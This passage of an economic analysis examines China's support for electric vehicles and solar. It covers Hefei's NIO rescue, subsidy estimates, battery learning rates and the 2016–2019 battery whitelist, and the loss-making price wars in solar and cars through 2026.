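Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, then led a rescue of NIO. NIO (2020) announced that state investors would pay 7 billion yuan for 24.1% of a company holding its core business in China, at a valuation 15% below NIO's recent market price. Hefei contributed 5 billion yuan of this for a stake of about 17%. In return, NIO moved its Chinese headquarters to the city.

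NIO's shares soared within months. South China Morning Post's *Betting on tech firms like NIO and BOE pays off* reports that Hefei sold most of its stake within a year for up to 5.5 times its investment. Li Bin's account in China Daily's *Anhui leverages new philosophy to succeed* (2022) suggests a smaller sale. He said NIO had paid 7.5 billion yuan to buy back state shares that had cost 1.5 billion. That is a fivefold return, but on only about a fifth of the 7 billion yuan invested. The Anhui government put the gains into another fund for the car industry.

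NIO still could not support itself after the rescue. It lost money again in 2023 and turned to the same state-backed investors for more in 2024, according to Shen's *NIO gets $471 million in Chinese state-backed funds* (2024). In February 2025, investment firms under the Anhui and Hefei governments supplied 2.8 billion yuan of that 3.3-billion-yuan round, TechNode reported in *China's NIO receives investment from local government funds* (2025).

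Anhui made more vehicles than any other province in 2025. Most of its output must come from firms other than NIO, which delivered only about 222,000 cars in 2024. BYD and Volkswagen have also invested in Hefei. Admirers of the "Hefei model" nonetheless often credit the NIO deal for the province's lead.

### Adding up the support

By the most widely quoted estimate, government support for electric vehicles totalled $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023. The estimate comes from *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), by Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington. The total consists of buyer rebates, the purchase-tax exemption, public money for chargers and other infrastructure, research funding, and government purchases of electric vehicles. Rebates and the tax exemption make up the vast majority.

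Kennedy had to estimate much of this from published rules. He assumes, for instance, that a quarter of the vehicles sold did not qualify for rebates and that local rebates added 15% to the central ones. For the tax exemption, he assumes an average price of 250,000 yuan for a passenger vehicle and 1.2 million yuan for a commercial one. China's tax authority has published much lower figures for two of the years he covers.

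| $ billion | CSIS estimate | Using the tax authority's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tax exemption, 2022 | 30.3 | 13.0 |
| All five kinds of support, 2022 | 45.8 | 28.6 |
| Tax exemption, 2023 | 39.6 | 17.2 |
| All five kinds of support, 2023 | 45.3 | 22.9 |

Using the official figures for both years would lower the 15-year total to about $191 billion. Kennedy kept his own because the tax authority has published no figures for earlier years and has not explained its assumptions. The official figures still look more accurate. They average about 13,000 yuan for each of the 9.5 million new energy vehicles sold in 2023, whereas a 10% saving on Kennedy's assumed passenger-vehicle price would be 25,000 yuan. Buyers of exported cars pay no Chinese purchase tax, which explains some of the gap. High sales of small, cheap models probably explain much of the rest.

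The total also excludes some small local rebates, cheap land, electricity and credit, city equity stakes, and everything paid to suppliers. The car industry borrowed at about 2% in 2022, half the average rate for business loans. CATL, the world's largest maker of car batteries, reported $809 million in subsidies in 2023, up from $77 million in 2018. Kennedy thinks the missing support could be about as large as the amount he counted. Share purchases should be counted differently from grants, however, because a government may get its money back, as Anhui did on some of its NIO shares.

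Support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023. As a share of sales value, it fell from over 40% in the early years to 11.4%. Kennedy gives two readings of these numbers. China's trading partners can point to 15 years of support that made it much harder for anyone else to compete. China's defenders can answer that a new industry should get heavy support and then less as it matures, and that $4,800 was less than the $7,500 credit then available to American buyers.

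Kennedy leans towards the trading partners' view. He argues that the support built up over 15 years and that his figures probably miss part of it. China still had about 200 electric-vehicle makers, with far more capacity than the home market could use, and very few of them made a profit. He blames a system in which support usually lasts too long and spreads too widely, and he doubts that Beijing was plotting to dominate the industry.

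His argument is stronger on the total than on the trend. The tax authority's figure implies support of only about $2,400 per vehicle in 2023, so the decline was probably steeper than his numbers suggest. The lack of profits is a better reason for doubt, since an industry that still needs help after 15 years has not passed Mill's test. Some leading firms were profitable, though. Li Auto, another start-up, earned 11.8 billion yuan in 2023, and BYD earned about 40 billion in 2024.

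### What the buyer subsidies caused

In a June 2026 study, Hao and Li estimate how many electric cars people would have bought without subsidies, using data on sales of each model in 79 cities from 2015 to 2024. They first estimate how buyers weigh price, range and other features, and what each car costs to make. They then simulate the market without rebates or the purchase-tax exemption.

With the subsidies, their model estimates sales of 12.0 million electric cars in 2024, slightly above the actual number. Without them, sales fall to 4.1 million even if battery costs and the choice of car models stay the same. Lower sales would also have given battery makers less experience, so batteries would have cost more, and fewer car models would have reached the market. Both effects would have reduced sales further.

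| Electric cars sold in 2024 without buyer subsidies (million) | Main estimate | Buyers less sensitive to price |
|---|---|---|
| Battery costs and models unchanged | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Battery costs respond | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Battery costs and models respond | 1.8 | 3.9 |

In the main estimate, a 1% price rise cuts a car's sales by almost 5%, a stronger response than most studies find. The right-hand column uses a more typical 2.5%, and about two-thirds of 2024 sales still depend on the subsidies.

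The estimate keeps chargers, plate privileges, the dual-credit rule, cheap land and city investment in place, so it does not show what would have happened without industrial policy. The national totals also depend on a large extrapolation. Hao and Li say that their cities account for about 42% of China's new-vehicle sales, yet their 2024 sample implies only 420,000 electric cars, which they multiply by about 28. The model also leaves out the second-hand market and buyers who wait in the hope of a better car next year.

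Hao and Li also divide the actual growth in the electric share of new-car sales among its causes, including better cars, more models and cheaper batteries. In their model, the share rose by 43.6 percentage points between 2015 and 2024. The causes are hard to separate because they strengthen one another.

Suppose better cars alone would raise the electric share from 1% to 10%, cheaper batteries alone would raise it to 5%, and both together would raise it to 30%. If the cars are counted first, they add 9 points and the batteries add 20. If the batteries are counted first, they add 4 points and the cars add 25. Neither order is the right one, so economists often use the average, called a Shapley value, which gives 17 points to the cars and 12 to the batteries. Hao and Li calculate it for six causes, which can be ordered in 720 ways.

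| Change between 2015 and 2024 | Average contribution (percentage points) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better cars, such as longer range | +45.5 | 0 | +67.9 |
| Wider choice of models | +14.8 | −20.1 | +66.9 |
| Cheaper batteries | +8.2 | 0 | +55.4 |
| Buyer subsidies | −13.6 | −56.1 | 0 |
| Incomes and market size | −3.3 | −23.3 | +31.4 |
| Changes the model cannot explain | −8.0 | −57.9 | +19.1 |

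The contribution of subsidies is negative because they were smaller in 2024 than in 2015. The figure measures the effect of cutting subsidies, so it is consistent with the finding that sales would have been far lower without them.

The ranges are wide because each cause has little effect without the others. A new car model attracts few buyers if it can travel only 150 kilometres on a charge, and cheap batteries add few sales if hardly any car models use them. Some combinations also produced implausibly high electric sales in the researchers' model, so they capped the electric share, and 12 of the 64 combinations hit the cap.

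The categories also overlap. Carmakers could afford to offer longer range partly because batteries became cheaper, and the rebate thresholds rewarded them for doing so. Some of the credit that Hao and Li give to better cars therefore belongs to cheaper batteries and policy. Their ranking supports the view that Chinese electric cars succeeded because they became much better, but it cannot show that quality mattered more than subsidies.

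Subsidies were not enough on their own. In *China's Electric Vehicle Industry's Internationalization*, testimony to a US congressional commission in 2023, Mazzocco pointed out that hydrogen fuel-cell vehicles had received similar incentives for just as long without a comparable commercial breakthrough. Battery cars also benefited from rapidly improving technology. Mazzocco expected the approach to be harder to repeat in AI because it relied so heavily on consumer subsidies.

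### Why private firms led

For decades Beijing favoured large state-owned carmakers and their joint ventures with foreign firms, and these dominated the petrol-car market. But state-owned firms and their joint ventures owned only three of the ten best-selling new energy vehicle brands in 2024, according to *How Local China Built the EV Boom* (Lu and Ma, 2026).

Lu and Ma trace this to the cities that the old policy had shut out. Central rules limited who could make cars, and state-owned carmakers kept their best work in their home cities. Other cities that wanted a car industry turned to private firms, which would move in exchange for land, loans or investment. Changzhou, near Shanghai, tried both a state-owned carmaker and a private one. BAIC, which is owned by the city of Beijing, began building a plant in Changzhou's Wujin district in 2015, but used it mainly for a minor two-seat model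 and closed it in 2023. Li Auto, a private firm, started building in the same district in 2016 and made all its main models there until 2023. By the end of 2024, 32 of Li Auto's roughly 100 suppliers were in Changzhou.

The joint ventures also had less reason to switch to electric cars, because a good one would have reduced their large profits from petrol cars. State-owned firms did make electric cars. BAIC was China's largest producer from 2013 to 2019, but it concentrated on taxis and shared cars, in line with the Beijing government's campaign against air pollution.

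Electric cars were also easier for newcomers to make than petrol cars. They have fewer parts, and a start-up could buy batteries from a supplier and did not need the decades of experience with engines that had been the established firms' main advantage.

Permission to build cars was harder to get. Beijing lowered the entry barriers in 2015, but a new firm still needed approval from both the planning agency and the industry ministry. By 2019 only 12 of roughly 100 aspiring carmakers had both. Firms that already had a licence for petrol cars could get one for electric cars through a simpler process, which Beijing had designed to help the big state-owned carmakers. The simpler process also meant that struggling regional carmakers could offer new firms the use of their licences. NIO had JAC, a state-owned firm in Hefei, build its cars under JAC's licence, and XPeng made a similar arrangement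 with Haima in Zhengzhou. The industry ministry tolerated the practice, and NIO was delivering cars in volume by 2018.

State-owned firms still appear to depend more on buyer subsidies. Hao and Li estimate that without the subsidies, traditional state-owned carmakers would have kept only 11% of their 2024 electric business, compared with 27% for Tesla and 18% for the newer Chinese start-ups.

### Fraud and failed carmakers

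Paying a subsidy for each car sold made fraud possible. In 2016 a scandal broke over five manufacturers that had collected more than 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) in subsidies by selling badly made electric vehicles to rental companies they owned. The government responded by having inspectors test vehicles and favouring more advanced models. The known fraud was small compared with total support, which Kennedy puts at an average of $6.7 billion a year between 2009 and 2017. But subsidies also attracted honest firms with poor products. Li and colleagues' review cites research by Wang and Xing, who found that such "lemon" firms may have damaged the reputation of electric cars in general.

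Cities lost money on carmakers that never reached mass production. Rugao, a county-level city in Jiangsu, put 6.6 billion yuan into a venture linked to the American sports-car maker Saleen, without properly checking its investors or its technology. The company made almost no cars. Rugao invested more in it than the 6 billion yuan that Li Bin's figures imply the state earned on its NIO shares. Nanjing backed Byton, a start-up founded by former BMW executives, whose plant stalled in 2020. With the city's help, Byton signed a rescue deal with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn in January 2021, as China Daily (2021) reported, but it never mass-produced a car.

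Nobody has a reliable count of the firms that entered. Mazzocco puts the number of electric-vehicle producers at up to 300 in 2021. Lewin and colleagues cite a December 2023 report that only about 96 had ever made a vehicle, and that 41 of those could make more than 10,000 a year. Li and colleagues' review counts about 50 active Chinese makers in 2024. The counts differ partly because firms closed and partly because the sources define carmakers differently.

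Local support also made it harder for weak firms to close. A city that has bought shares in a carmaker and lent it money could lose that money, as well as jobs and tax revenue, if the plant shuts. Lu and Ma find that these ties added to city debts and slowed closures, so many weak carmakers were still operating when a price war began in 2023.

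## Car batteries: costs that fall with production, and a rule favouring domestic makers

China's rebates for electric cars also created a market for batteries, which account for about a third of the cost of making an electric car. Lithium-ion cells cost around $9,200 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 1991 and $78 in 2024, according to IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades*. The cells in a standard electric car, which would have cost nearly $600,000 in 1991, now cost about $5,000.

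In 2014 the leading Chinese battery makers had higher costs than their Japanese and Korean rivals, but by 2020 they had closed the gap. Subsidies for car buyers helped by increasing the number of batteries the Chinese firms made. So did a rule that, for three and a half years, denied those subsidies to cars with foreign firms' batteries.

### What a battery maker learns

A battery pack contains modules, each with tens to hundreds of cells. The cells account for 70–80% of the pack's cost and are difficult to make. In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) describe a process with hundreds of settings, in which tiny impurities can ruin the output. Engineers cannot work out the best settings from theory alone, so they rely heavily on experience.

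The most visible saving comes from reducing scrap. Tesla and its Japanese battery supplier Panasonic initially scrapped 80–90% of their Nevada factory's output, which began in 2017, and took years to cut that to 15%. A factory makes almost seven cells for each one it can sell when it scraps 85% of them, but fewer than 1.2 when it scraps 15%, so it spends far less on materials and machine time per good cell. Engineers also learn to run the line faster, which spreads the cost of the machines over more cells.

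Plant size, lithium prices and new chemistries also affect battery costs. Cheaper batteries in turn raise production by helping to sell more cars. IntelliNews reports that prices have fallen by 19% with each doubling of the world's cumulative output since 1998, but that figure reflects all these effects as well as learning.

Wartime production provides a cleaner test of whether producing more lowers costs, because armies ordered weapons to win the war, not because weapons had become cheaper. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) used data on military products from the Second World War and found that production experience lowered costs by roughly as much as technical progress that did not depend on production.

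### Working out battery costs from car prices

Battery makers keep their prices and costs secret, so Barwick and colleagues worked backwards from the prices of cars. They collected sales, prices and features of electric models in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, covering over 95% of world sales, and identified the battery supplier for each model. They then split each car's price into four parts:

car price = battery cost + other car costs + battery maker's markup + carmaker's markup

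The researchers estimate a carmaker's markup from how buyers respond to price, because a carmaker can charge more above its costs when buyers respond less. On average, a 1% price rise cuts a model's sales by about 3.5%. For a firm with only one model, this implies a markup of 1/3.5 of the price, or $10,000 on a $35,000 car. The researchers adjust the calculation for firms that sell several models.

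The researchers estimate the battery maker's markup by modelling the bargaining between each carmaker and its supplier, which gives about $117 per kilowatt-hour. CATL, the largest Chinese supplier, reported an average of only $83 for 2015–2020, so the model may overestimate markups. This has little effect on the learning rate, which stays between 6.7% and 8.7% across the degrees of bargaining power the researchers tried.

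Subtracting both markups from a car's price leaves the cost of the battery and the rest of the car. Battery cost rises with storage capacity, while other costs depend on features such as size and horsepower, so comparing car models gives a rough estimate of battery cost per kilowatt-hour.

Efficient suppliers also tend to win more orders, which could make experience seem to cut costs more than it does. The researchers therefore use differences in experience that government policy created. A supplier whose batteries happened to go into generously subsidised cars gained experience faster, whether or not it was efficient. If its costs also fell faster, experience is a likely cause.

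This approach works only if the policies affected costs only by changing how much suppliers produced. Chinese suppliers also received grants, cheap land and cheap credit. The study accounts for permanent differences between suppliers and for changes that affect the whole industry, but a gradual increase in help to Chinese suppliers could still be counted as learning. CATL's reported subsidies were still small in 2018, so grants probably explain little of the result, but cheap land and credit are harder to rule out.

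### How large the learning rate is

The January 2025 version of the paper shows how much the estimate depends on which other causes the researchers take into account.

| Causes taken into account | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Battery chemistry, lithium prices and car features | 13% |
| Also technical progress across the industry | 8.9% |
| Also plant size | 9.1% |
| Also the carmaker's own experience | 7.5% |

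Barwick and colleagues preferred an estimate of 7.5% in that version, but the current National Bureau of Economic Research abstract gives 9.2%. An earlier figure of 8.6% appears in EPIC's *Hyuk-soo Kwon, University of Chicago* (2024), a notice for a talk on the paper. Neither the abstract nor SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a Stanford summary of the revised paper, explains the change. The table shows that a modest change in method could account for it. The January results are compatible with any rate from about 1% to 14%, so all three figures are well within the margin of error.

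Even a low learning rate has a large effect when production grows quickly. A supplier whose cumulative production grows from 10,000 car batteries to 640,000 has doubled it six times. A learning rate of 7.5% would then lower the part of its cost that depends on experience by 37%, and a rate of 9.2% would lower it by 44%.

The study finds little sign that battery makers learn from one another. A firm learns only 4.4% as much from a battery made by a domestic rival as from one it makes itself, though this estimate is imprecise. In solar, by contrast, knowledge seems to have spread between firms and even between cities. If battery makers learn mainly from their own production, concentrating output in a few firms lowers costs. At a 9.2% learning rate, one firm that has made a million batteries has experience-related costs 27% lower than each of ten firms that have made 100,000.

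It also weakens one standard argument for subsidies, that rivals copy what a pioneer has learned. Barwick and colleagues offer a different argument for subsidies. In their model, CATL keeps only 22% of the total benefit from its additional experience, and carmakers and car buyers get the rest through lower prices. CATL therefore has too little reason to expand early at a loss, even if no competitor learns from it.

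### Subsidies and learning together

Buyer subsidies and learning reinforce each other. Subsidies increase car sales, making the additional batteries lowers the manufacturer's costs, and cheaper batteries increase sales further. The researchers measured this by running their model with and without each. SCCEI's summary gives higher figures for learning than the January version, in line with the higher learning rate.

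| | January 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of battery cost decline due to learning | 35.5% | 42% |
| Share due to industry-wide technical progress | 39.9% | 34% |
| Rise in electric-car sales from subsidies alone | 29.9% | 27.9% |
| Rise from learning alone | 78.3% | 95% |
| Rise from both | 170% | 204% |

The revised figures imply that about 3.0 million electric cars would have sold in the 13 countries between 2013 and 2020 with neither subsidies nor learning. Subsidies alone would have raised this to 3.8 million, learning alone to 5.8 million, and both together to 9.0 million.

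Both versions stress that subsidies and learning together raised sales by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Part of that difference is compounding, which occurs whenever two percentage increases combine, even if neither strengthens the other. Compounding alone would give 7.4 million cars, and the feedback between subsidies and learning accounts for the remaining 1.6 million. Subsidies raised sales by 56% with learning, but would have raised them by only 28% without it. Studies that treat battery costs as fixed therefore underestimate the effect of subsidies by about half.

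### The battery whitelist, 2016–2019

From January 2016 to June 2019, China subsidised an electric car only if its battery came from a supplier on a government whitelist, and every supplier on the list was Chinese. This was a local content rule, one that ties a subsidy or market access to domestically made parts. A carmaker could still buy batteries from Panasonic or South Korea's LG and Samsung, but its customers would lose a rebate worth tens of thousands of yuan.

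Chinese companies supplied the batteries for fewer than 70% of the electric models on sale in China in 2016 and for almost 90% in 2019. BYD made batteries only for its own cars in those years, so CATL was the leading approved supplier for other carmakers. Both firms grew much faster than their main foreign rivals. Carmakers rarely change an existing model's battery supplier, so the orders CATL won under the rule tended to last.

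Costs at the two Chinese firms, BYD and CATL, then fell quickly. In 2014 the experience-related part of their cost averaged $750 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $650 at the leading Korean firms and $550 at the Japanese ones. The Chinese firms caught up with the Koreans by 2018 and the Japanese by 2020, when China's battery exports were the cheapest of any major exporter's. Foreign carmakers also used more Chinese batteries, which powered almost none of the electric models on sale outside China in 2016 but 11% of them in 2020.

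In the model, the whitelist was not the main reason for this rise. It increased Chinese suppliers' sales between 2016 and 2020 by 24%, so they would have made about four-fifths of those sales without it. China had been the largest electric-car market since 2015, and its carmakers already bought most of their batteries at home. The model may understate the whitelist's effect, however, because it leaves out suppliers' decisions about where to build factories. If a Korean firm gave up on a Chinese plant because of the rule, for example, the estimate would not include the effect of that decision.

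Foreign suppliers sold 14% less than they would have without the whitelist. They were therefore slower to learn how to cut costs, which raised the price of electric cars in Europe and North America. Chinese buyers also paid more. Chinese carmakers lost money from the rule in 2016 and 2017, when some had to give up cheaper foreign batteries, but they gained from 2018 as domestic batteries became cheaper.

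Foreign governments and companies objected to the rule, and some questioned whether it was legal under World Trade Organization agreements. China dropped it in 2019, before anyone brought a formal case. By then CATL and BYD had enough experience to compete without it.

### Why the same rule would have failed five years later

The researchers also simulated a whitelist that ran from 2021 to 2024 instead. The table compares its effects with those of the actual rule, using the January figures.

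| Gain or loss ($ billion) | Actual rule, 2016–2019 | Simulated rule, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese battery makers | +3.17 | +0.29 |
| Chinese carmakers | +0.19 | −1.40 |
| Chinese car buyers | −0.80 | −3.39 |
| Chinese government (lower subsidy spending) | +1.08 | +2.85 |
| China in total | +3.65 | −1.65 |
| Other countries studied | −5.88 | −1.87 |

By 2021, battery makers could save less by learning from production. Batteries cost $600–800 per kilowatt-hour in 2014, and a 9.2% saving on $700 is $64. By the early 2020s they cost less than $200, so the same percentage saves under $20. It also takes longer for a firm to double its total production once it has made a million batteries. Without the earlier whitelist, Chinese suppliers would have been further behind Japanese and Korean ones, so Chinese carmakers and buyers would have given up more by switching to Chinese batteries.

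The delayed rule looks less harmful to the Chinese public than it was because it saves the government $2.85 billion. Most of that saving comes from selling about 300,000 fewer electric cars, even though the policy was meant to promote them. The dollar amounts are rough because the simulation assumes that the industry's structure and subsidy rates stayed as they were in 2020. The revised abstract still reports that a five-year delay would have left China worse off.

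Even without learning, the actual whitelist would have given China a small gain of $0.67 billion, because it moved profits from foreign firms to Chinese ones. Learning raised the gain more than fivefold. It also raised the loss to other countries, which SCCEI now puts at $7.64 billion instead of $5.88 billion.

The United States introduced local content rules for car batteries in its Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, when Asian firms were already far ahead. Barwick and colleagues expect the short-run effects to resemble those of the delayed Chinese rule. *Industrial Policies for Multi-Stage Production* (Head, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such rules quadruple the expansion of American cell factories but eliminate more than half of the extra electric-car sales that unconditional buyer subsidies would bring. A 2024 version of the model left out learning by doing, which is the main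 way new factories could eventually make up for those lost sales.

### Who gained from each country's subsidies

A subsidy for car buyers helps the firms that make the batteries, wherever they are. The next table, also from the January version, shows the gains from central-government subsidies between 2013 and 2020. Gains are the benefits to buyers plus the profits of carmakers and battery makers, minus what governments spent.

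| $ billion | US subsidies | European subsidies | Chinese subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the subsidising governments | 13.10 | 16.44 | 22.27 |
| Gain to the US and Canada | 8.09 | 2.32 | 1.22 |
| Gain to Europe | 2.24 | 3.03 | 1.05 |
| Gain to Japan and South Korea | 5.65 | 5.49 | 0.11 |
| Gain to China | 0.49 | 0.75 | 29.89 |
| Total gain | 16.47 | 11.60 | 32.27 |

European subsidies benefited Japan and South Korea more than Europe, because Europeans bought many imported cars and most cars sold in Europe had Japanese or Korean batteries. Even without the whitelist, China kept 93% of the gains from its own car subsidies, because it imported few electric cars and made most of its batteries at home. The whitelist further reduced the benefits to other countries.

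SCCEI's summary of the revised paper repeats several of these figures, although a higher learning rate should have changed them. The summary also attributes the American subsidies to the Inflation Reduction Act, which became law two years after the data end.

The totals probably overstate the gains because they count the profits that carmakers earned on electric cars but not the profits that they or their rivals lost on petrol cars. The omission affects all three columns, so the comparison of who gained is more reliable than the claim that each subsidy paid for itself. The totals also exclude environmental benefits, which the researchers estimate separately to be about as large.

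### Subsidies and new inventions

Learning on the factory floor is separate from research. When the researchers added each battery maker's patents to their analysis, the learning rate barely changed. Subsidies may also encourage research. To examine this, *Industrial Policies and Innovation* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), a companion study by several of the same economists, matched government policies around the world with car-industry patents from 2008 to 2023.

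The share of the car industry's industrial policies aimed at electric vehicles rose from almost none in 2008 to nearly half in 2022. Carmakers and battery makers that received 10% more in electric-vehicle incentives produced about 4% more electric-vehicle innovations, measured by patents. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling the incentives would raise patenting by about a third.

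Governments may favour firms that were about to invent more anyway. The economists tried to correct for this and got similar estimates. They found that firms tend to keep inventing in the technologies they already know, which helps explain why carmakers with long experience of petrol engines did not simply move their research to batteries. The incentives had no detectable effect on inventions for petrol cars.

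## Losses after dominance: the price wars in solar and cars since 2023

Chinese firms dominate solar panels and electric cars, but since 2023 price wars have pushed most panel makers into losses and cut carmakers' profits. In the first nine months of 2026, 22 core Chinese solar companies lost a combined 31.4 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion). Chinese officials call this involution (*neijuan*), meaning competition so fierce that firms expand and cut prices without earning profits.

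### Why too many factories open and too few close

When many cities back the same industry, each gains from its own new plant, but the resulting lower prices hurt plants everywhere. Solar firms expanded quickly after 2020, and by late 2023 new factories were opening faster than demand was growing. Wei (2026), in *Investors Bet on the Bottom of the Solar Cycle*, describes how prices then fell at one step of production after another, starting with polysilicon.

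A plant that loses money can still be worth running, so falling prices may not close even the weakest plants. Suppose a polysilicon maker's cash cost, which covers power, materials and wages, is 35,000 yuan per tonne. Building the plant cost another 15,000 yuan for each tonne it will produce at full output, and the maker can't recover that money by closing.

| Price per tonne (yuan) | Profit or loss per tonne if the plant runs | Loss per tonne if it stands idle |
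|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | +5,000 | −15,000 |
| 40,000 | −10,000 | −15,000 |
| 30,000 | −20,000 | −15,000 |

At 40,000 yuan, the owner loses money either way but loses less by continuing to produce. JA Solar's accounts fit this pattern. The company lost 3.6 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, but its operations brought in almost 4.0 billion yuan in cash (Lu Ruyi, 2026, *Six Solar Giants Lose 25 Billion Yuan in Three Quarters*). Much of the difference is probably the cost of factories it has already paid for, although a firm can also raise cash for a while by selling off inventory or paying suppliers later.

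When the price of polysilicon falls below a maker's cash cost, the maker loses less money by idling its plant than by running it. OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers* reported that by July 2026 prices had fallen below most makers' cash costs and the industry was using only about a third of its capacity. But idle plants can restart when prices recover, and the added supply pushes prices down again.

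Local governments and banks also keep weak firms open. Lu and Ma found this in cities that had invested in carmakers. Lü Jinbiao, an adviser to the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, said in an interview that banks remain fairly patient with solar firms that have lost money for years, because the banks still believe in the industry's long-term prospects (Cai 2026, *A Conversation with Lü Jinbiao*).

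The four largest producers account for two-thirds of the polysilicon oversupply, according to Bernreuter Research's *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese* (2025). Lü says firms added more than 3 million tonnes of annual capacity in the latest round of building, all of it using similar advanced technology. The excess is therefore not mainly in old or badly run plants. When most plants have similar costs, a price low enough to close one hurts nearly all of them, so each owner has reason to wait for the others to give up.

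### Solar: three years of losses

Nineteen of the 22 core solar manufacturers lost money in the first nine months of 2026. One of the other three, Hengdian, earns much of its profit from magnets and lithium batteries. LONGi, one of the largest panel makers, has lost money for twelve quarters in a row, since the end of 2023. Tongwei, the largest polysilicon producer, had its first annual loss as a listed company in 2024. The loss was 7.04 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *China's Polysilicon Industry Slashes Output to Record Lows as Prices Collapse* (2025). Tongwei lost 6.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, 28% more than in the same months of 2025.

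Firms outside the core steps did better. Wei counts 99 listed solar companies in all. Of these, 43 lost a total of 37.1 billion yuan and 56 earned a total of 36.1 billion. The most profitable was Sungrow, which makes inverters, the devices that turn a panel's output into current the grid can use.

Developers in China installed about 111 gigawatts of solar power in the first nine months of 2026, 53.9% less than a year earlier. This comparison exaggerates the weakness in demand, because developers had rushed to finish projects in early 2025 before less generous pricing rules took effect that June. In the third quarter of 2026, installations were about 38% higher than a year earlier.

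Unsold polysilicon rose from 522,000 tonnes in July to about 587,000 at the end of October, enough to supply wafer makers for six and a half months at their usage of roughly 90,000 tonnes a month. Producers cut output by 19.5% in November, to 88,100 tonnes, and planned about 85,000 for December, according to Yicai's *December Polysilicon Output Expected to Fall to About 85,000 Tonnes* (2026). If wafer makers keep using 90,000 tonnes a month, December's output would reduce the stockpile by about 5,000 tonnes, and clearing it at that rate would take almost ten years.

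The third quarter did bring smaller losses at most of the big manufacturers.

| Company | Second quarter of 2026 (billion yuan) | Third quarter of 2026 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Tongwei | −2.68 | −1.64 |
| Jinko Solar | −1.73 | −0.29 |
| Daqo (polysilicon) | −0.79 | −0.41 |
| Aiko Solar | −0.31 | +0.05 |
| Trina Solar | +0.01 | −1.67 |

Some of the improvement came from accounting. Lu Ruyi (2026) reports in *First Polysilicon Results of the Third Quarter* that Daqo attributes its smaller loss to higher sales and to a slight rise in polysilicon prices, which reduced its inventory write-downs. Higher prices also raise costs for firms that buy polysilicon. Wei finds that losses grew mainly at companies that sell a large share of their finished modules abroad, because module prices were slower to rise and overseas inventory was still clearing. But LONGi's operations brought in cash again,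 and Tongwei's did so for the second quarter running, so the big firms are in less immediate danger than their losses suggest.

### Cars: thin margins at home, growing exports

China's car industry as a whole is still profitable, but its margin has been shrinking. Profit was 4.3% of revenue in 2024, 4.1% in 2025 and 3.3% in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association in Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026). In September 2026 the margin was 1.4%, the lowest for any month on record, and profit was 68% lower than a year earlier.

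These figures cover petrol as well as electric cars, so they do not show how profitable electric cars are. Gasgoo's *China Auto Industry Profit Margin at 3.3% in First Nine Months* (2026) notes that September was especially hard for makers of petrol cars. The totals also appear to include parts suppliers, because revenue comes to 344,000 yuan per vehicle, far more than most Chinese buyers pay. A battery would then be counted twice, once when the carmaker buys it and again as part of the car.

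Cui blames the price war above all, but costs per vehicle also rose by 7%, more than the 5.8% increase in revenue. The price of lithium carbonate, a battery material, doubled, and memory chips became much more expensive. The price war made it harder for carmakers to pass these increases on. Domestic retail sales of passenger cars also fell by 22.3% in the first ten months, according to Wu and Lin (2026) in *Carmakers' Third-Quarter Reports in Perspective*.

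Exports offset part of this. In October China exported 606,000 new energy vehicles, 2.4 times as many as a year earlier. Exports of all vehicles passed a million a month for the fifth month in a row, and over the first nine months they accounted for 35.3% of the industry's sales. Exports are also more profitable. In the first half of 2026 BYD's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the cars) was 21.7% abroad, about 6 percentage points higher than at home, and Changan's was 8.5 points higher abroad. Foreign tariffs could reduce this income.

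BYD earned 22.3 billion yuan in the first nine months, 4% less than a year earlier, but its third-quarter profit rose by 28%. Wu and Lin also compare ten listed carmakers, whose combined profit fell by more than 30% to 48.2 billion yuan. BYD, Chery and Geely earned a total of 50.2 billion, so the other seven lost about 2 billion. Solar has no comparable group of profitable leaders. The car industry's shake-out therefore looks closer to an ordinary one, in which stronger firms earn enough to outlast weaker ones.

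### The campaign against involution

Polysilicon makers first tried to organise their own solution. In December 2025 the leading firms set up a 3-billion-yuan joint company, which Tongwei's chairman, Liu Hanyuan, said would regulate the flow of polysilicon, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon leaders warned off coordination over monopoly concerns*. A larger plan was to raise about 50 billion yuan to buy and idle roughly a third of China's capacity. pv magazine (2026) reported that on 6 January 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation called the participants to a closed-door meeting and warned of monopoly risks.

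Two days later, the government announced the end of export tax rebates for solar products, according to IEA PVPS. The rebates had refunded value-added tax to exporters, which let them charge foreign customers less. Ending them removed one reason to expand for export but did nothing about existing factories.

Officials then turned to prices. On 6 August eight polysilicon makers, which control over 90% of the capacity in effective use, pledged not to sell below full cost, including the cost of their plants. They agreed to accept inspections and to report one another for breaking the pledge (Zhang 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). The following week nobody bought any polysilicon (Willis 2026, *China's polysilicon market halts as industry enters wait-and-see phase for price rebalancing*).

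By mid-November the quoted price of the main grade was 43,000 yuan a tonne, but only one or two producers were selling, according to TMTPost's *Solar Supply Chain Struggles to Pass On Prices*. Customers were using up their own stocks, and wafer makers, whose prices were falling, could not easily pay more. The quoted price is therefore weak evidence of what producers could get for large volumes.

In September the planning agency and the market regulator issued cost-accounting rules for industrial products in general, which are meant to settle what counts as illegal low-price dumping (Yu 2026, *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars*). Regulators are to use the seller's own production cost where possible. Otherwise they use the industry average and allow prices somewhat below it (Yan 2026, *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products*).

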